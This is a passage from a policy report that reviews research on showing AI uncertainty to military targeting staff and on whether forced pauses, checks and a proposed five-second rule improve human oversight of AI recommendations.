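The simplest way to display uncertainty is a number, and people respond to it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online volunteers to predict from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The volunteers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Each volunteer made 40 predictions and, after each one, chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence score, given as the number of times out of 10 it was correct on similar people.

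Volunteers who didn't see the AI's confidence scores relied on it about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final answers weren't detectably more accurate. The volunteers tended to do badly on the same cases as the AI, so when a low score led them to doubt its answer, they usually had no better answer of their own. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

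An officer is in the same position if all she has is the picture the software has already analysed. The score can give her reason to distrust the label, but it can't help her identify the building. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that most research on measuring uncertainty concentrates on AI systems in isolation. That research doesn't address what the person can add.

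*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found a modest benefit from showing uncertainty. The US Army's research laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas ran the study with 445 online volunteers, who each made 40 two-way choices, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction improved accuracy a lot. Adding the uncertainty improved it a little more, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Showing the uncertainty didn't measurably slow people down. Seven of the 148 people who saw it were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction.

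In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single figure with a spread of figures, and a needle on a dial with a cloud of dots. Neither difference in format detectably affected accuracy, so format probably matters less than whether the figure is right, at least for simple choices. The figures in this experiment were unusually good because the researchers already knew the correct answers and used them to check the uncertainty before showing it. They write that using their method without knowing the answers would be "reckless and naive". The experiment shows what good uncertainty figures can do, but an armed force would still have to produce them.

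The wording should also show where the number came from. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second version prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were, which matters because nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

### Likelihood and confidence in the sources

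Intelligence analysts had to show what they did not know long before machine learning. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US rule on analytic standards, separates how likely a claim is from how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for it, including the quality of the sources. In the 2015 version, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. The directive also bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

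An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a ship might also say there is a 50% chance that it carries weapons, but with low confidence, because an hour spent finding the ship's cargo documents might show whether it does.

If an officer has to choose immediately, the threshold formula uses only the likelihood. Confidence in the sources helps the officer decide whether to check again before choosing. The system can show part of that confidence by giving a range. If the estimate is 90% with a plausible range of 70% to 98%, a new source could easily move it across a threshold, whereas an estimate of 90% with a range of 88% to 92% probably won't move much.

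Software engineers use "confidence" for what the directive calls likelihood. An intelligence officer who sees "91% confidence" beside the warehouse could reasonably think the sources are excellent, when they are one drone pass and a six-year-old record. A better screen would show two lines, "Likelihood of missile storage: 91%" and "Basis: weak, present use not confirmed".

Without an agreed scale, people read words for probability very differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductory phrases. They relied on it 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time after "I'm pretty confident it's", although few writers would intend any difference. The exact gap is uncertain because all the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. People responded much more consistently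 to clear expressions of doubt. After "I'm not sure, maybe it's", for example, they relied on the answer 4% of the time.

### When the output is prose

Language models often have some internal indication of doubt that readers never see. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can see the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with readers' estimates. Across the two main experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions, which the researchers had picked to cover a wide range of model confidence.

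Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal probability for each answer, so that low-probability answers began with an expression of doubt. This narrowed the gap between readers' confidence and the model's, and helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

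A system that says "I'm not sure" can also help people use its answers better. In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it and less inclined to agree with its answers. According to the paper's summary, they were also less likely to rely on it too much and answered more questions correctly.

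The system has to express doubt selectively. If every paragraph begins with "I'm not sure", readers can't tell the weak claims from the strong ones and will probably learn to skip the phrase. For a military summary, the experiments support short text with a warning on each doubtful claim. A long justification may make readers more certain without giving them better reason to be.

### A set of possible answers

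Instead of one label with a percentage, the system can show a short list that will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual method, conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Engineers collect objects whose identity they know and that the classifier has not learned from. Say there are 99.
2. For each object, they subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A score of 0.1 means that the classifier did well, and 0.9 means that it did badly.
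3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee they take the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose that score is 0.85.
4. For a new object, the software lists every label that would score 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives a new building 70% for missile store, 20% for food depot, 7% for school and 3% for workshop, the list is "missile store, food depot". For a 95% guarantee, the engineers would use the 95th score. If that score is 0.94, the cut-off falls to 6% and "school" is added to the list. Crisis mode could make this change automatically, so the officer would see a possibility that the ordinary screen leaves out.

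The guarantee holds because the new object is, in effect, one more draw from the same pool. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that it falls in the lowest 90. The classifier's own percentages needn't be well calibrated, though a poor classifier will produce long lists.

But the guarantee is only an average. If 100 of 1,000 buildings are schools, the lists could include the right label for 855 of the 900 other buildings but only 45 of the schools, and still be right 90% of the time overall. Engineers can calibrate each type of building separately if they have enough examples of each. When a list has only one label, that label isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right, because the guarantee covers short and long lists together. The guarantee also fails if the new object doesn't come from the same pool as the calibration examples,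 which can happen with decoys or in unfamiliar conditions.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people used such lists to label images. They were more likely to pick the right label when the list was shorter, and they did better overall when they had to choose from the list than when they were free to ignore it. Both results pose a difficulty for crisis mode, because a stricter guarantee makes the lists longer and an officer must be free to reject what the software offers.

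Forcing people to choose from the list can cause errors even when it raises average accuracy. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied cases in which a person would have been right alone but fails because the right label isn't on the list. Using human predictions from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm. A list with a 95% guarantee can omit the right label in up to 5% of cases, and someone who must choose from it will be wrong in all of those. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but for targets the list should be a prompt, and an officer who recognises a school should be able to say so even if it isn't on the list.

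### Competing explanations

A list of labels doesn't show what evidence would distinguish them. *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), describes armoured vehicles in a valley, too spread out for a defensive position and too irregular for an attack. Staff suggest that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then search for radio signals, supply vehicles and communications that would fit one explanation or the other. The display would put the explanations side by side, with the evidence for and against each.

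The evidence is most useful when it is much more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose the warehouse stands at 91% for missile storage, the only alternative is a food depot, and a new drone pass shows three things:

| Observation | Chance of seeing it at a missile store | Chance of seeing it at a food depot | Effect on the odds of a missile store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed guards | 80% | 40% | × 2 |
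| Trucks arriving at night | 60% | 50% | × 1.2 |
| Refrigeration units on the roof | 5% | 50% | × 0.1 |

Two of the three observations favour the missile store, but if all three are independent, together they multiply the odds by 0.24, and the probability falls from 91% to 71%. A screen that only counted supporting observations would make the missile store look more likely. The staff would have to estimate the percentages, but even rough estimates would show that the refrigeration units matter most.

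Software may fail to generate the right explanation, which was Talbert's worry about options being lost at an earlier stage. The display should therefore include "none of these" and let analysts add their own explanations. It should also link each item to the original image or report. A language model's account of why it reached a conclusion is a poor substitute because it may be invented.

When the system proposes a plan, explanations and assumptions are more useful than percentages. Pfaff argues that calibration and similar tests help least when the output is a plan or an assessment of enemy intent, because nobody can know in advance whether it is right, and the outcome may not show whether it was. For example, a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. A commander can do little with "73% chance of success", but the staff can check a stated assumption such as "assumes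 that the bridge is intact, last seen on Tuesday".

### Age, origin and what nobody checked

Each important fact needs its own date, showing when someone observed it rather than when someone uploaded or reformatted it. If a drone confirmed a warehouse's location yesterday but nobody has confirmed its function for six years, a single "last updated" field would show yesterday's date for both.

Provenance should also show which items share an origin, for example with the label "three documents, one source".

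The screen should distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "did not search". In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to Holland Michel's report, crews had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the mistake. An empty warning panel is reassuring whether or not the system has searched, but it should be reassuring only if it has. The same applies to the anomaly flags added to Maven after Minab.

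The case for showing age and origin rests more on such incidents than on experiments. It is still strong, because the staff need this information to choose a useful check, and a date is harder to misread than a probability.

### Declining to recommend

Sometimes the system should make no recommendation. Suppose it answers 1,000 queries and gets 100 wrong. If it declines 300 of them, including 70 it would have got wrong, it makes 30 errors in the remaining 700, or about 4%. If it declines 300 at random, the error rate stays at 10% and the staff have 300 more cases to work through. Declining therefore helps only if the system can pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong.

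In unfamiliar conditions, the system's confidence score is a poor guide to what it does not know. Simple facts about the evidence would be a better basis for withholding a recommendation, for example when no source on a building's present use is less than a year old, when two sources contradict each other, or when the terrain is absent from the training data. The screen should then give the reason, such as "No recommendation: present use unconfirmed since 2020", and keep the raw evidence available to the officer, since a blank screen would only push her to guess.

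When a missile may be on its way, the system should show the information it has, with the main doubt beside it. If it declines to answer, the crew still has to decide, but with less help.

### Does all this overload a hurried reader?

Explanations can slow a decision. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took over a second decision after seeing an AI suggestion. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long when the important features were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text explanation. If an officer needs ten seconds for a recommendation with no explanation, 100 recommendations take about 17 minutes. If text explanations make each one take four times as long, the total is about 67 minutes.

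Crisis mode is partly meant to make people think for longer, but they may not do so where they need to. In the same experiment, people took only about half as long when the AI's recommendation matched their first choice. An officer who already believes that a building is a missile store will probably hurry past the details if the software's assessment matches hers, so the system has to show any serious doubt before she opens them.

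Showing a forecast's uncertainty can also make people less confident in their decisions, as planners reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). Their confidence had no significant relation to how well they did, though, so the drop isn't evidence of worse decisions. Lower confidence would be a problem if it made an officer freeze with seconds left, but it would help if it led her to make a phone call when she had hours.

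None of these experiments put trained military staff under a real deadline. Zhang and colleagues did the opposite, making their volunteers wait ten seconds before answering. The nearest evidence comes from emergency medicine. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) reviews research in which stress narrowed people's attention and worsened communication and recall, though people could still carry out well-rehearsed checklist actions. It also cites findings that people rely more on AI when they have had little time to look at a case themselves, and judge its advice better when they have enough time to consider it afterwards.

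This evidence favours a short warning that always appears in the same place and that crews have practised using. For the warehouse it might read "Present use last confirmed six years ago. Could be a food depot." That takes a few seconds to read and shows what most needs checking. The probabilities, sources and rival explanations can sit one click below for anyone who has the time. The captain of the Vincennes knew about the aircraft for roughly four minutes, but a gun battle took up most of his attention, and even two short sentences might have been too much for him. The single word "climbing" beside the aircraft's track would have been easier to notice.

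## Do forced pauses and checks improve decisions?

Crisis mode locks the "Approve" button so that an officer takes in the warnings before she acts. Researchers have tried similar steps on online volunteers, and hospitals have imposed them on doctors and surgeons. The closest military evidence is on how often cadets follow bad advice, with or without a pause.

### How often people follow bad advice

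Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified military task. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

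People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background in it and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more deferential, but changing an answer isn't a mistake when the advice is right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough detail to find the right answer. When the algorithm was wrong in those rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%.

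The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains the gap but say they can't prove it, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

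Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but it also means a vendor's exaggerated claims about testing could mislead trained officers more than civilians.

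Kahn and colleagues also report a figure that is probably too high: both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a serious problem. The figure is based on 516 of the cadets' rounds, close to the number expected if every easier round with AI advice counted (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Those would include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

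Everyone in both surveys answered before seeing the advice, so the 8% and 18% were measured with a simple form of cognitive forcing already in place. Neither survey can show how much worse people would have done without it. The design also couldn't measure the effect of taking a system's silence as reassurance, as some Centcom staff reportedly did before Minab.

### What a deadline does

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. Online volunteers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and logical rules from which a careful person could always work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some volunteers saw its advice immediately, while others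 had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

In the main experiment, half of the 316 people worked with a clock set to a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien. The clock turned red when the time ran out, but they could take longer.

| | Agreed with bad advice, no clock | Agreed with bad advice, clock | Time per puzzle, no clock | Time per puzzle, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
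| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

Bad advice here means a wrong or second-best medicine. The order made no detectable difference without the clock. With the clock, people who saw the advice first agreed with bad advice much more often. Answering first prevented most of that increase but added 14 seconds per puzzle. Average scores under the clock were about the same, 74% with advice first and 76% with an answer first. People who deferred to the AI picked up its correct answers as well as its errors.

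Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. If recording a judgment first took an extra 14 seconds per target, it would add about 19 hours of staff time a day, or between two and three eight-hour shifts. This is a minimum, because judging a real target would surely take longer than an alien puzzle.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, gave a less clear result. Each volunteer alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and agreement with advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. The difference seems to have been small because volunteers who began without a clock sped up once it appeared and stayed fast in the next block, after it had gone. If officers behave similarly, removing a deadline will not by itself slow down a staff that has been rushing all morning.

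The volunteers who agreed with bad advice most often in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of the hard, timed puzzles, answering first raised these volunteers' scores from 55% to 70%. More independent volunteers scored about the same either way but took longer when they answered first. An armed force could look for the same difference in training before deciding that everyone needs the same check.

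### Waiting, asking for advice, and answering first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of making people think. Their 199 online volunteers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise something visible in the photograph.

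Some volunteers saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away. Others had to go through one of three forcing steps, which were to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, to click a button to request it, or to answer first and then revise. These are the combined results for finding the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
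| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

On questions where the AI was wrong, immediate advice cut people's success rate from 49% to 8%. The forcing steps recovered less than half of that loss. They did not change overall accuracy, so people must have done worse on the questions where the AI was right. The figures imply that success on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

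This difference would matter to a military even though the totals match. Suppose a targeting cell followed the same pattern with 100 recommendations, 25 of them wrong. With immediate advice, it would accept 16 wrong targets and 54 right ones. With a forcing step, it would accept 12 wrong ones and about 50 right ones. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, avoiding four wrong strikes makes up for 36 missed targets, and the cell misses only about four more. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cell gains nothing. These percentages come from decisions about pictures of food, so only the pattern should be taken seriously.

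Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the wait, the button and the answer recorded first. But splitting 199 people among so many designs leaves small groups, so the result doesn't show that the three work equally well. It also doesn't support putting a timer on the "Approve" button. The volunteers had the photograph in front of them for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared, which gave them time to form their own view. An officer who sees "missile storage, 91%" and then waits 30 seconds already knows the system's answer when she starts to think about her own.

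The researchers split the volunteers into two halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Both halves got better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only the higher-scoring half clearly improved at getting the whole answer right, including the replacement, going from 2% to 11%. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

The half of participants who gained most from the forcing steps also disliked them. Their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 out of 5, and their trust in it fell too, while the other half showed no such drop. Across all the designs, people performed best when the AI was wrong if they were using the systems they liked and trusted least. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between pauses, and a military that surveys its staff may hear the most complaints from the people the pause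 is helping.

### What extra time does by itself

The experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) comes closer to testing a pause with the recommendation already in view. Forty-seven online workers saw a student's details alongside an AI's prediction and predicted whether the student would pass a course. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on until the time was up. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were right.

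In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, producing a false one that workers should have been able to question. Workers disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time helped people use knowledge they already had, but it had no detectable effect where they had nothing to add to the machine's prediction.

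The evidence is thin, since each of the two main percentages rests on only 94 answers. The 25-second cases also had both a later deadline and a longer compulsory wait, so the gain may have come entirely from the later deadline. If so, a compulsory wait would not help an officer who can already take as long as she likes.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* also derives a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time between cases. Staff should spend the minimum on cases where the AI is confident and the rest on the doubtful ones. Suppose they have 1,500 seconds for 100 recommendations, and the AI has low confidence in 20 of them. If each confident case gets 10 seconds, each doubtful one gets 35, compared with 15 seconds per case if the time were divided equally.

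That uses scarce attention well if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and extra time doesn't help in cases where the AI is confident. Both conditions can fail in targeting. The school in Minab had an official entry that looked reliable, so under this rule it would probably have been given ten seconds. The age and independence of the evidence would be a safer guide than the AI's confidence.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, found that delaying an algorithm's response helped users judge its accuracy. Other work suggests that a delay also affects how much people trust the answer, though not always in the same direction. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) report that *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, whereas Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived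 as Better* relays a warning that people may assume a slower answer is better.

Those findings may well depend on the task and on what people think the machine is doing. For a military system, an easy precaution is to display the reason for the wait. If the screen shows "analysing" for 30 seconds, officers may credit the software with careful work on the target that it hasn't done. The message "Locked for 30 seconds so that you can check the sources" avoids this and makes clear what the officer should do.

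### Hard stops and overridden alerts

Hospitals have long used software that interrupts professionals in a hurry. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another, the system can show an alert the doctor can dismiss, or it can block the order with no way to override it, which is called a hard stop.

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop, an alert that blocked most attempts to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. After 57% of the alerts, doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with about 14% in the comparison group. But the block delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the researchers ended the trial early.

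This trial is some of the strongest field evidence that a machine can make trained people stop, but the alert also delayed treatment for four patients. The trial doesn't show whether patients were better off overall, because it measured what doctors ordered and was too small to count the bleeding that the alert prevented. In a military system, a hard stop could similarly delay support for a unit under fire. It therefore needs a quick override, and in a crisis somebody has to be awake and authorised to grant it.

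Softer alerts cause less delay, but doctors dismiss many of them. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) found that American primary care doctors accepted about 40% of drug-interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% appropriate. So a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, since many alerts warn of risks the doctor has already considered. But about a third of the reviewed overrides were judged inappropriate, and counting overrides doesn't identify them.

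The reasons doctors gave were not very reliable either. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed that only 43 did. Officers who choose a reason from a menu when requesting a waiver could easily make promises they don't keep too. A reason such as "Will confirm by drone before release" is a safeguard only if someone later checks that the drone pass took place.

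Some hospitals make drug interaction alerts harder to override. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a Japanese hospital whose system required a password to override an alert. They warn that too many alerts can lead clinicians to override important ones along with trivial ones. Requiring a password leaves a record of who took responsibility, which is useful afterwards, but a tired doctor can type it without reading the alert.

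Much of the research on alerts is also weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 13 randomised trials and 56 studies that compared a hospital before and after it introduced alerts. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join. Only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes, so in the other 44 a difference between winter and spring could look like an effect of the alerts.

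### Checklists

The surgical checklist that the World Health Organization introduced in 2008 requires the team to stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each stop, someone reads out specific points, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and others confirm them aloud.

Early studies of the checklist found large improvements. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world adopted it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital with itself before the change, so other improvements at the time could explain part of the drop. A later Norwegian trial introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order and found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

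When Ontario made surgical checklists compulsory, David Urbach and colleagues compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk, so there was less to gain, and three months of data before and after the checklist was introduced may have been too little. The more worrying explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Hospitals reported that they almost always used the checklist, but nobody measured how they used it. In the earlier studies, local hospital teams trained staff and promoted the checklist, whereas staff who are ordered to use it can fill in the form and change very little else.

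A targeting cell that received crisis mode as a software update would be more like Ontario's hospitals than the eight volunteer hospitals. The staff would need to practise the check, and their commander would need to show that she expected it to stop some strikes.

### When a pause becomes a wait to click

People respond less and less to a signal that repeats without consequence, an effect called habituation. If 95 of every 100 recommendations are sound, 95 of every 100 pauses will turn up nothing, and the officer learns from experience that checking carefully is usually wasted effort. After a few hundred pauses, she may use the time to answer messages instead.

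Pausing on fewer cases can help officers catch more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A 30-second pause on each recommendation takes more than eight hours in total, and only one pause in 20 involves a wrong recommendation. If officers pause on just the 100 most doubtful cases, and these include 30 of the wrong recommendations, the pauses take 50 minutes and almost one in three involves an error. Suppose also that officers who pause on every case get bored and catch 20% of the errors, while officers who pause only on doubtful cases stay alert and catch 60% of the errors they pause on. Officers would then catch ten errors with the universal pause and 18 with the selective one.

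Those catch rates are invented, and the selective pause lets 20 errors through without a pause. It is better only if someone can identify the doubtful cases and if rare pauses keep people alert. Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the most effective forcing steps for the small share of decisions where they are likely to make a substantial difference.

What an officer has to do during a pause matters at least as much as how often she pauses. She can wait out a countdown or tick a box marked "I have reviewed the evidence" without looking at the evidence. Requiring her to enter her own judgment before she sees the machine's forces her to look at the picture, although she can still guess. A better task is to find something that appears only in the evidence, such as the date when someone last confirmed the building's use, or the strongest reason to think it is a food depot. Even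 then, officers will start copying and pasting their answers if nobody ever reads them.

The shortest compulsory wait in the experiments described here was ten seconds, so they do not directly support a five-second rule. A five-second wait could prevent an accidental click and might interrupt someone who was pressing "accept" at a steady pace, but it is too short for them to open a second source.

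### From online workers to a targeting cell

In all these experiments, the volunteers had the evidence they needed to catch the AI's mistake. The rice was in the photograph, and the rules for treating the alien were on the screen. An officer often has no such evidence, and a pause will then help her less than it helped the volunteers.

The AI's suggestions in the experiments were also often wrong, about 25% of the time in the food task and 42% in the student task, which gave the volunteers frequent reminders to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Users of a military system that is right 98% of the time would probably be less watchful than these volunteers, which would increase the need for a check and make habituation more likely.

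Volunteers risk a bonus of a few dollars, while an officer may kill people or fail to protect them. Higher stakes could make the officer more careful, but the doctors in the alert studies overrode important warnings even though patients' lives were at stake. The doctors are the better comparison in most ways, since they are trained, busy and interrupted many times a day. But a doctor can usually examine the patient and often learns whether the treatment worked, while targeting staff see a place through sensors and may never find out what was in the building.

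Participants in the online experiments worked alone, so the experiments didn't test the effect of rank. A major who must record her own judgment before seeing the software's may already know that the general wants to strike the target. Surgical teams have a similar hierarchy, and the surgical checklist deals with it by giving nurses a scripted reason to question a surgeon. Crisis mode could protect the second analyst in the same way by making such questions part of the procedure.

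The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to military decisions than their size. Online volunteers under time pressure and doctors on busy wards both let errors through when accepting was the easy option, and both behaved differently when a system made them do something first. That is enough evidence to justify trying a check that asks operators for their own answer before showing them the AI's on deliberate targets, where a minute's delay does little harm, but not enough to set the length of a pause for missile defence.

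An armed force could improve on this evidence fairly cheaply by planting false targets among the recommendations during exercises and randomly assigning staff to an ordinary screen, a timed pause or a specific check. It would need about 220 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 9% in the share of false targets approved, and more if a few officers made most of the decisions. If only 5% of recommendations were false, each group would need about 4,400 recommendations. A higher share of errors would shorten the exercise, but it would also prompt officers to look for them.

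## What pause rules have been proposed, and what does policy require now?

No experiment has established how long a military pause should last, but several people and organisations have proposed rules. The proposed pauses range from delaying a single attack by five seconds to taking a system out of use after a disaster until someone has worked out what went wrong.

### Five seconds before an attack

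Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that autonomous weapons give a human at least five seconds to decide before a lethal engagement. The weapon could not fire during that time, and an operator could review the planned engagement and stop it.

The rule would not apply to systems that shoot down munitions already in flight. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the examples of Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. For other urgent missions, a commander could waive the five-second requirement, subject to notifying Congress. The group compares this to existing congressional notifications about cyber operations and covert action. It doesn't specify whether a waiver would cover one attack or a whole campaign. If it could cover a whole campaign, a commander could suspend the rule for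 an entire war by signing one waiver on the first day.

In the group's paper for Congress, the rule covers autonomous engagements, but in its shorter article the rule covers the time between any lethal recommendation by a machine and the resulting attack, even when an officer approves it. Only the wider version would apply to decision-support systems such as Maven.

The article describes a hypothetical naval officer whose screen recommends attacking a fast boat, with 94% confidence. At 40 knots the boat would cover about 100 metres in five seconds, so waiting that long would usually do little harm. But the officer needs to know whether the radio signal in the file comes from this boat, and whether the software was trained on this type of hull. She can't find that out in five seconds unless the answers are already on the screen. The group accepts this, and says that operators also need training,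 a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question recommendations.

Five seconds would have made little difference to the incidents described so far. Staff chose the Minab target well before launch, the crew of the Vincennes had minutes, and the operator who fired at Flight 752 took 43 seconds. The rule is better suited to faster and more automated weapons. Its main effect there might be to prevent full autonomy, because a weapon would have to give someone a chance to decide, and the armed forces would have to justify every exception.

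### Does the research support five seconds?

The argument for five seconds is that it falls midway between the minimum of about three seconds people need to form even a basic picture of a situation and the point, at about seven seconds, when their understanding stops improving.

These figures come from a laboratory study of driving by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017). They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars they remembered on a view of the road from above. People's accuracy about the number and position of the cars levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The study didn't test five-second scenes, and its results fit a minimum of seven seconds or more at least as well as a minimum of five. The speed result is also discouraging,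 because an object's movement is often the best clue to what it is. The study also didn't test whether people could recognise objects that had been deliberately disguised.

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its upper limit for pauses on research into tools that help soldiers tell friends from enemies. In that research, delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse. Those delays meant soldiers saw outdated positions, whereas an operator who spends ten seconds thinking in front of a live screen still sees current ones, so the finding doesn't show that ten seconds of thought is too long.

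The group's main historical example is the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The operator had less than ten seconds and, in the group's view, was more a witness than a decision-maker. If ten seconds was too short for a trained operator, five would have been too, and the group concedes that its rule would not have solved the problem. The rule might not have applied anyway, because it exempts defences against incoming missiles. The Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the machine's own error could have triggered the exemption.

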